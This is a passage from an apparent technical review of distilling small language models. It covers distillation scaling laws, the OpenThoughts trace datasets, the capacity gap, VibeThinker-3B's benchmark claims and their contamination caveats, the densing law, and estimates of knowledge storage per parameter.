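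A looser on-policy method needs only the teacher's text output. The developer shows the teacher a student's attempt and asks it to correct or grade it, then trains the student on the correction or uses the grade as a reward. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies might defend against distillation, counts corrections and feedback on candidate solutions among the outputs that can leak a model's abilities.

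### Distillation scaling laws

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, ran the largest controlled study of the first method that they knew of. Their teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The formula they fitted predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N_Sᵅ + B/D_Sᵝ)ᵞ,

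where L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on ordinary text, N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it reads during distillation. The bracket is the familiar penalty for too few parameters and too little data. G is a factor that depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached with no teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's parameter count and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is therefore as useful as a large one trained briefly, if both predict text equally well.

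The formula also shows that a student trained on a modest number of tokens does better with a good teacher than without one. With enough tokens, ordinary training overtakes distillation from all but the best-chosen teacher, and larger students need more tokens to reach that point. With unlimited data, a student of a given size reaches about the same loss either way, so the teacher speeds up learning without raising the limit on what the student can learn, at least when the task is predicting web text.

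Compute is another reason to prefer ordinary training when the developer has no teacher yet. By the 6ND rule, training a 3-billion-parameter student takes about 18 billion operations per token. Running a 30-billion-parameter teacher over the same text, at two operations per parameter, adds 60 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found that if the developer also has to train the teacher and will use it for only one student, using the whole compute budget for ordinary training of the student always gave a lower loss. Distillation saves compute when the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

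They also worked out how to divide a compute budget that has to cover pre-training the teacher, running it over the student's text, and training the student. For a student under about 3 billion parameters and a budget of around 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go to pre-training the teacher. At around 10²⁵ FLOP, training the student and running the teacher should get roughly equal shares, with much less for pre-training the teacher. For students above about 10 billion parameters, a small budget should go mostly to training the student, and a large one should be split evenly between the three. When the budget has to cover all three, the best teacher is only slightly larger than its student, because a much larger one takes too much compute to run over all that text.

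These results may not carry over to reasoning traces. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for distillation from sampled text but have not tested this, and they say their web text is poorly suited to studying reasoning. Web text contains everything a student needs to learn to predict web text, so a teacher can only speed up that learning. But it contains relatively few full worked solutions to olympiad problems, so a teacher may teach the student something about solving them that it would not find in any practical amount of ordinary text.

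### Dataset size and curation in OpenThoughts3

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic open study of trace distillation, with more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces. Each experiment trained the same student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), on 31,600 examples and scored it on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The researchers varied one step of the recipe at a time and kept the best-performing option. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, until the final experiments, which compared teachers. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into small models and reported that this worked better than running reinforcement learning on a small model directly.

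The choice of training questions strongly affected the students' scores. Students trained on the best source of code questions averaged 17.2 points higher across eight tests than those trained on the worst. Whether people or models had written the questions made little difference. Students trained on the best model-written mathematics set scored 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and those trained on the best human-written set scored 58.5. Using more sources lowered scores because the extra ones were worse. Students trained on two code sources averaged 41.3, and those trained on sixteen averaged 36.4. Selecting hard questions, or questions that drew long answers from a model, added 4 to 6 points over random selection.

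Checking the teacher's answers, a central step in the standard recipe, did not help. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and used filters to cut them to 31,600. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for a half verified by a GPT model and 41.9 for the full set. A trace with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps, and filtering also tends to remove the hardest questions, where the teacher fails most often. The result applies to a strong teacher on well-chosen questions, and checking might help more with a weaker teacher.

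Having the teacher answer each question 16 times worked about as well as collecting 16 times as many questions. Good questions are scarce, and repeated answers let the team build a much larger dataset from the same sources. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The table compares the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, with its starting point and with earlier models from the same project. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

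| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The first increases combine the effects of dataset size and recipe, but the last two models had similar amounts of data, and the better recipe still added 14.6 points on AIME 2025. With the final recipe, scores also rose steadily as the dataset grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, most clearly in mathematics and code. Guha and colleagues had removed training questions that closely resembled the tests and did not look at AIME 2025 until they had settled the recipe, so the gain is unlikely to come from memorised answers. One of the student's scores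 fell, from 12.7 to 10.2, on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

This is good evidence for part of the discovery claim, because a 7-billion-parameter model plainly has the capacity for much more competition mathematics than its original training taught it. It does not show how much of the teacher's scale this required.

### School problems and competition problems

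A smaller experiment shows that the gains can be uneven. Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's 3-billion-parameter base model, on the outputs of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The student learned from summaries of the commercial models' reasoning because companies usually hide the full reasoning.

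| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

Training on the traces instead of bare answers added 48 to 51 points on GSM8K but only 1 to 5 points on MATH. Allouah and colleagues describe the two results as the same pattern, despite the large difference in size.

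Part of the GSM8K gain was probably easy to achieve. The base model's score below 1% suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form, which any set of worked examples would fix. School problems also need only a few steps of arithmetic, which a 3-billion-parameter model has likely seen many times in pre-training, so the traces may have taught it when to use skills it already had. Competition problems need techniques that the student may not have learned, and a few thousand examples are not many to learn them from.

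The teacher does not seem to have been the main limit. In the same paper's other experiments, an open 7-billion-parameter teacher, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, brought the same student to about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. Those scores are about as high as the student reached with the commercial teachers, although the open teacher solved only 62% of the MATH problems itself. The OpenThinker3 student scored 90.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but it had more than twice the parameters, trained on hundreds of times more examples, and had already scored 70.8% before distillation.

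### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher often produces a better student, but not always. A student can learn less from a teacher much stronger than itself than from a weaker one, a finding called the capacity gap.

In controlled runs, Busbridge and colleagues held the student fixed and improved the teacher. The student's loss first fell and then rose, while the distance between the two models' probability distributions grew throughout. A strong teacher's probabilities may depend on distinctions that the small network cannot compute, so the student would use some of its limited capacity on patterns it can only approximate.

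The factor G in their formula, which captures the turning point, depends on the ratio of the teacher's loss to the loss the student would reach on its own. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is a difference in learning ability, and that size is only one part of it. A student of fixed size can make use of a better teacher if it trains on more text. The best teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size, so larger students do best with stronger teachers.

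The evidence on reasoning traces is more mixed. Yuetai Li and colleagues also reported a capacity gap there, in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025). Kajitsuka and colleagues reran that work with its public code and data, and added the student's score before distillation, which the original had left out. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on about 5,000 traces and evaluated on five mathematics tests. In most cases, distillation made the student worse. The original experiments had therefore largely compared how much distillation harmed the students, which is a poor basis for choosing a teacher.

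The cause is uncertain. These students had already been through a lot of instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on another model's style may have overwritten some of it. Students that went through fewer parameter updates lost less. This also undermines Li and colleagues' proposed remedy of mixing traces from a weaker and a stronger teacher, because their mixed runs used a tenth as many updates as the runs they were compared with. When Kajitsuka and colleagues equalised the number of updates for a 7-billion-parameter student, traces from the strong teacher alone did as well as the mixture or better.

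The original design also kept only the questions that both teachers solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning but removes a strong teacher's most practical advantage, which is that it solves more questions and so produces more training data.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own test on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. They chose tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One comparison was between a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 72-billion-parameter one. The other was between two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that writes short reasoning and one that writes long reasoning. The table gives the students' average accuracy.

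| Teacher | All questions that teacher solved | Only questions both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.49 | 65.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.95 | 64.34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (short reasoning) | 68.09 | 64.92 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (long reasoning) | 69.09 | 66.11 |

With equal data, students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 1.4 points higher than students of the 72-billion one, as the capacity gap predicts. When students trained on everything their teacher had solved, those of the larger teacher scored half a point higher. The largest differences came from tasks on which one teacher solved many more questions than the other. In Dyck Languages, a task about closing brackets in the right order, the large teacher solved 90 training questions and the small one 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average, but by only 3.25 points when both groups trained on the same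 questions.

The capacity gap remained in the comparison of teacher sizes, where distillation clearly worked on 11 of the 15 tasks and the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher on 8 of those 11. The gap appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks in the comparison of short and long reasoning, and on 1 of 5 when the teachers came from Google's Gemma 2 family. Most of these are single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so results on any one task are noisy. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, none showed a capacity gap with every seed. They conclude that the gap is real but usually small, and that a clearly stronger teacher makes up for it.

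OpenThoughts found that a weaker teacher can produce a clearly better student. R1 beat QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But the student averaged 44.2 on the eight tests when trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics traces, and 41.6 when trained on R1's. A capacity gap could explain this, but so could style, since QwQ-32B and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may write in similar ways. Closeness in size does not explain it, because the smallest teacher in the comparison, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced by far the worst student average, 30.6.

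It seems to help to measure the student's accuracy before distillation, because distillation can lower it severely. In tests by Kajitsuka and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on an object-counting task fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher. On multi-step arithmetic, the 0.5-billion-parameter student rose from 27% to as high as 89%. The researchers suggest that a large accuracy gap between teacher and student before training is an easy-to-measure sign that distillation will help. They set the threshold at 30 points, and none of the three tasks they tried just below it improved reliably.

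Using more of the strong teacher's correct answers also helps, as does including several answers per question. Short trial runs with more than one teacher help too, because a teacher's own test scores do not reliably predict its students' scores. Another remedy is the "teacher assistant" that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2020, a model of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then trains the student. On-policy distillation should help as well, because the teacher scores only text that the student is able to write, though its scores may still depend on distinctions that the student cannot make.

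## What counts as matching a larger model

Claims that small models now equal much larger ones on hard tasks usually mean that they score similarly on a published test. A stricter standard is the same score on questions written after the small model's training ended, which it can't have memorised. Another is the same score with the same compute per answer, so that the small model doesn't get thirty attempts where the large one gets one. The strictest standard is that the small model matches the large one across the whole range of tasks that people use the large one for.

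A model can meet one of these four standards and miss the others. VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, is a good test case because its developers compare it with models more than 300 times its size and have published results that are relevant to all four.

### The VibeThinker recipe

Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in June 2026. Its predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, came out in November 2025, and the company presented it as evidence that a very small model could keep a long chain of reasoning coherent. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how close a slightly larger model could come to the leading systems. They did only post-training, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open base model from Alibaba.

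The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The team took mathematics problems with trusted answers and programming problems with reliable tests, and rewrote them into many new problems. Teacher models answered each new problem several times, and the team used the majority answer as the key, as with phi-4. They kept several traces per problem that passed the answer check, and removed samples that shared runs of words with the test sets.

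The student trained for five passes over this whole collection, then two more over a hard subset. That subset contained only traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

Xu and colleagues call the teachers "strong" but do not name them. On WeiboAI's *VibeThinker-3B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user asked why the model still identified itself as DeepSeek. A reply, apparently from the developers, said that some of the mathematics traces came from open datasets of mixed origin. DeepSeek's much larger models probably wrote some of those traces.

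Reinforcement learning came next, first on mathematics, then code, then science. The team removed all problems that the model always or never solved, since it would learn nothing from them, and gave the most weight to problems it solved about half the time. A later mathematics phase gave shorter correct solutions higher rewards. If two attempts at a problem are correct, one with 10,000 tokens and one with 20,000, the shorter gets 1.2 and the longer 0.8, instead of 1 each. Wrong attempts still get 0.

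Training on code and then science can erode what the model learned from mathematics. The team therefore collected correct traces from the versions saved after each stage and fine-tuned a single model on them, mainly using traces to which this model still assigned fairly low probability. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow detailed instructions.

### Scores on published tests

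The table compares VibeThinker-3B with a similar-sized model and five large ones, using the scores Xu and colleagues report. AIME 2026 has 30 questions, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems graded automatically by running the code.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
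|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 91.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

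On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B ties with DeepSeek V3.2, a model 224 times its size. But the five large models all score between 91.3 and 95.8, or roughly 27 to 29 questions out of 30, and these scores are too close to the maximum for the test to separate the models well. Small tests are also noisy. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, notes that one AIME question is worth more than three points and that two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which removes most of that noise from their own model's score, but the other models' scores may be based on fewer runs.

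IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because scores in the table range from 48.7 to 82.5. VibeThinker-3B solves about 306 of the 400 problems on average, against 313 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 330 for GLM-5. With that many problems, the statistical uncertainty on a score near 76 is about two points, so VibeThinker-3B is level with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, and probably somewhat behind GLM-5. Its lead of almost 28 points over Qwen3.5-4B is far too large to be noise.

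Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also cautions in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developer reported the model's scores itself and took the other models' scores from their own reports and from public leaderboards. The scores in the table did not all come from the same test harness, the software that gives a model the questions and marks its answers.

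The evaluation harness can affect scores considerably. For mathematics, Xu and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a language model that judged whether two answers were equivalent, and they let the model being tested write up to its maximum length. A stricter grader or a shorter limit would give the same model a lower score. Raschka discusses the published figures without rerunning the tests, so his article does not independently confirm them.

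He also notes that Xu and colleagues did not run controlled comparisons for every stage of the recipe, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the teachers' traces and how much from reinforcement learning. The base model may also have contributed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that one effect reported for Qwen models disappears on the Llama and OLMo model families because it came from Qwen's pre-training, not the method under test. VibeThinker-3B is also built on a Qwen model. Repeating the recipe on another base model would show how much it depends on Alibaba's earlier training.

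*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) retested small models that others had improved with reinforcement learning. Scores changed with the random seed, the prompt wording and even software settings, and many of the gains were much smaller than the original papers had claimed. This criticism applies best to claimed gains of a few points. A jump from the high 40s to the mid-70s on 400 problems would be too large to come from these factors alone.

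### Questions written after training

A model can also score high because the test questions were in its training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of school-level word problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several model families, including Microsoft's phi models, did worse on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. In *MathArena*, Balunovic and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and report strong signs of contamination in scores on AIME 2024.

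*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for contamination directly, whereas these methods infer it from a gap in scores. The study gave four recent base models a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some of them wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The study counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer all matched. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of the main GPQA set, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 0.8% and none. One of the programs ERNIE reproduced kept a spelling mistake from the original.

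The study then recomputed each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Reported average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, because a model might well be able to solve some of the questions it has memorised. It is also incomplete, because a model can memorise a question without reciting it under this procedure.

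Developers can also inflate a score without using any test questions, by training on many similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and reproduces a study that looked for it in coding agents, which are models that work through programming tasks step by step. The testers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a known benchmark. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals. But these drops occurred in large models, so when a small model matches a large one on a familiar test, both scores may be inflated.

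Outsiders can't yet check VibeThinker-3B's training data. In another thread on WeiboAI's *VibeThinker-3B* page, the developers say that they used public datasets and may release more details, with no fixed date. Their filter for shared word sequences would catch copied questions but could miss paraphrases. Their method of rewriting known problems tends to produce new ones that closely resemble competition questions, much like the exercises that gave phi-1 its lead on HumanEval.

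The model scored higher on AIME 2026 (94.3) than on AIME 2025 (91.4). A model that relied on leaked questions would normally do better on the older paper, which has had longer to spread. The scores are only weak evidence against memorisation, because the two papers may differ in difficulty.

The stronger result comes from LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests. Xu and colleagues tested the model on eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, each with four problems. The model wrote four independent Python solutions to each problem, with no retries. Of the 128 submissions, 123 passed all the hidden tests.

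| Model | Accepted submissions out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 116 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 |
| GLM-5 | 98 |

The Decoder reports in *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* that the contests took place after training finished. Xu and colleagues call the contests unseen but give no end date for training, and their report appeared only two weeks after the last contest. If The Decoder is right, the model has passed a real test on new questions.

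The ranking may not mean much. Each problem appears four times, so one hard problem can account for four failed submissions. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in a single contest, and seven of the other thirteen models in the full comparison also failed exactly four submissions there, which suggests that they all failed the same problem. The contests are also easy for the best models, so they can't show how far the small model trails them.

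GLM-5 comes last in the table, although it clearly beats VibeThinker-3B on LiveCodeBench. The results for every model except VibeThinker-3B seem to come from LeetCode's own public ranking, where the settings may have suited some models better than others. The contests are therefore good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new problems of this kind, but not that it is a better programmer than GLM-5.

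### Compute per answer

Xu and colleagues also report higher scores for a method they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment, or CLR, which takes far more compute per question. The model attempts each problem 32 times. For each attempt it lists five claims on which the solution depends, then goes back and tries to confirm or refute each one. The attempt gets the weight

r = (v/5)⁵,

where v is the number of claims that hold up. An attempt with five sound claims has a weight of 1, one with four has 0.33, and one with three has 0.08. The method adds up the weights of all attempts that reached the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose 20 attempts arrive at 204, each with one failed claim, and 12 arrive at 210 with none. The totals are 6.6 for 204 and 12 for 210, so the method returns 210 even though most attempts gave the other answer.

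CLR raises the model's score from 94.3 to 97.1 on AIME 2026 and from 76.4 to 80.6 on IMO-AnswerBench, putting it ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 on both. Raschka advises keeping these figures separate from the ordinary scores. The large models' published results are presumably for ordinary attempts, and 32 attempts with checks might raise their scores too.

Without CLR, VibeThinker-3B uses less compute than Qwen3.5-397B if both write equally long traces. At two operations per parameter, VibeThinker-3B needs 6 billion operations per token. Qwen3.5-397B is a mixture-of-experts model with only 17 billion parameters active per token (the "A17B" in its full name), so it needs 34 billion. One attempt by VibeThinker-3B therefore uses about a sixth of the compute, although Qwen3.5-397B has 132 times as many parameters in total. With 32 attempts, VibeThinker-3B uses nearly six times as much compute as a single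 attempt by the larger model, not counting the compute for checking claims.

Trace length could change that comparison considerably. When a user complained that the model often stopped mid-thought, the reply on WeiboAI's page acknowledged that its reasoning was still rather long and suggested allowing 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for hard problems. VibeThinker-3B would lose its advantage on a single attempt if it wrote about six times as many tokens as Qwen3.5-397B.

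### The whole range of tasks

VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2 on GPQA Diamond, well below the 80 to 88 of the large models in the table, and CLR adds only 2.7 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not matched general-purpose systems. They attribute the gap to factual knowledge, which they say needs many parameters, while reasoning compresses into few. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-4B has only a billion more parameters and scores six points higher.

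The match also weakens on harder programming problems. On OJBench, a set of competition problems, VibeThinker-3B scores 38.6, while DeepSeek V3.2 scores 48.4, Kimi K2.5 54.7, GLM-5 55.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 58.8. OJBench checks solutions with automatic tests, and Xu and colleagues claim frontier-level performance on this kind of verifiable task. They are right that the small model beats an older large one, DeepSeek R1 0528, which scores 33.6. But the best large models lead by about 10 to 20 points on this test, where scores are still far from the maximum.

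Many people now use large models as agents, which search files, run programs and call other software over many steps. Raschka notes that, according to its developers' model card, VibeThinker-3B was not trained in tool use or agentic programming. None of its published tests measures that kind of work.

Small models can handle at least simple function calling, which means choosing a software function and filling in its inputs. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tested Qwen-3 4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. It got 96.0% of the "Simple" tasks right, against 72.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 72.9% for GPT-5.2. The small model used the paper's own prompting method, which avoids the formal definitions that the software normally requires.

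That probably accounts for much of the gap. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 95.5% in the "Multiple" category, far higher than in "Simple", which suggests that its errors on the simple tasks had more to do with format than ability. It was slightly ahead, at 92.0% to 90.5%, in the category that combines parallel and multiple calls. A correct function call is also only one step for an agent, which may have to make dozens in sequence and recover from its mistakes.

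*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, is an early warning against judging a student model by the tasks on which it resembles its teacher. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the results about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the students had picked up its style and confidence but had closed little of the gap in factual accuracy and problem-solving, except on the kinds of task that were common in the training data. Reasoning traces contain much more of the teacher's method than those short answers did, and automatic marking is less affected by style, but the gains from training on them are still narrow.

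Inkling Small is a more recent example. Thinking Machines released it as a companion to its Inkling model, which has more than three times as many parameters. Inkling Small is small only by that comparison, since it has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Inkling Small 40 and Inkling 41 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number.

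The near-tie on the index hides differences in both directions. Inkling Small is slightly ahead on Humanity's Last Exam (32% to 30%) and GPQA Diamond (89% to 87%). It is behind on agentic tasks and factual knowledge, though The Decoder gives no figures for those gaps. Since the smaller model does better on GPQA Diamond's expert science questions while knowing fewer facts, the benchmark must test a good deal of reasoning as well as recall. A company choosing a model for an agent by the index alone would miss the larger model's advantage on agentic tasks.

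### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest have tried to express such matches as a trend over time. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capacity density as

density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach the same score. They evaluated 29 open base models and found that the highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 170 over those 26 months.

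One of the pairs behind the trend is Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, and MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which roughly equalled it in February 2024 with about a third of the parameters. This reduction took four months, slightly faster than the law predicts.

Xiao and colleagues calculate a model's effective size using two fitted curves. The first is a scaling law that predicts a reference model's loss on the test answers from its size and amount of training data. The second is an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score. They use the second curve to find the loss that corresponds to the model's score, then use the first to find the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have that loss.

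With invented constants, and the size N in billions of parameters, the two curves might be

loss = 0.15 + 0.52/N^0.25,

score = 1/(1 + exp(10 × (loss − 0.5))).

Suppose a model with 2 billion parameters scores 60%. The score curve gives a loss of 0.46. Subtracting the 0.15 that no increase in size can remove leaves 0.31, and a reference model needs about 8 billion parameters to reach that value. The density is 8/2, or 4.

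The same curves show that the method is more sensitive to small score changes near the top of a test. Raising the score from 60% to 65% increases the effective size from 8 billion to about 11 billion, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases the effective size from about 250 billion to 7.7 trillion, a factor of 30. The true constants differ from these, but any S-shaped curve flattens near its ceiling, so a few leaked questions or more lenient grading could multiply the density of a high-scoring model.

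Xiao and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way. For the first curve, they trained reference models with between 5 million and 830 million parameters on at most about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount the calculation assumes. Most of these models were too weak to score above chance on the tests, so the team used larger, well-trained models to fit the second curve.

The choice of reference data also affects what density means. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens is rated denser than a reference model trained on 1 trillion if it performs better, even when its data and methods are no better. Some of the growth in density may therefore come from developers training small models for longer, which reduces the parameter count but not the training compute.

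The law is based on five tests: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Xiao and colleagues say in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the tests and the reference models. Two of the four models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had largely memorised HumanEval. Those models are newer than the ones used to derive the law, but the programming tests have been public for years.

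The law covers only base models, so it doesn't apply to reasoning models such as VibeThinker-3B. Xiao and colleagues found that distillation and pruning (removing parameters from a trained model) usually produced small models with a lower density than the originals. Their examples predate the reasoning traces that made VibeThinker-3B possible.

A rough calculation with VibeThinker-3B shows how much the choice of test can matter. It uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, as a makeshift reference. On IMO-AnswerBench they score 61.9 and 75.6. VibeThinker-3B scores 76.4, so its effective size is at least 120 billion parameters and its density at least 40. On GPQA Diamond they score 71.5 and 80.1, both above VibeThinker-3B's 70.2, which puts its effective size under 20 billion and its density under 7. Its density is therefore at least six times higher on olympiad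 mathematics than on graduate-level science.

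## How much factual knowledge a small model can hold

VibeThinker-3B does much worse on GPQA Diamond than on olympiad mathematics, and its developers attribute the gap to factual knowledge, which they say takes many parameters to store. If they are right, step 2 of the argument from small models, that the skills behind a matching score fit in few parameters, holds only for tasks that need few stored facts. Researchers can estimate how many parameters a set of facts needs, because facts require a minimum amount of storage and experiments show roughly how much one parameter can store.

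### The information in a fact

It takes log₂ n bits to record which of n equally likely possibilities is true. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses founding years as an example. If a model knows only that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, it needs about 9 bits to pick out the right year from about 500. Other knowledge can reduce this a little, since far more universities opened in the twentieth century than in the sixteenth. But a model can't work out the exact year an obscure museum opened from its name, so it has to store the remaining bits.

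Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a dataset in which they knew the cost of every fact. (This is Yuanzhi Li, who also worked on TinyStories.) They invented people and drew the details of each one's life at random from fixed lists:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
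| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of work | Depends on employer | 0 |

Storing the facts about each person takes a little under 47 bits, not counting the name. The city of work adds no bits per person, because it is always where the employer has its headquarters. Once a model has stored a list of 263 headquarters, it can work out the city for any number of people. Arithmetic similarly takes little storage, because one procedure covers every sum.

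### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on short biographies of up to 20 million people. From each model's errors, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored to perform that well, then divided by its number of parameters. After enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of the model's size, depth or design. At that rate, storing the biographies of ten million people takes about 235 million parameters. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

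Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorize because they contain no pattern to learn. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, carries 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions make it possible to compress the string to 200 bits, the model must hold the other 504. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

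The usual range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter comes from these two results, but the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar random-data experiment in which another family of small models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The paper does not present this as an upper limit.

At 2 and 3.6 bits, the ceilings for a small and a large model are:

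| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 billion bits (0.75 gigabytes) | 10.8 billion bits (1.35 gigabytes) |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion bits (250 gigabytes) | 3.6 trillion bits (450 gigabytes) |

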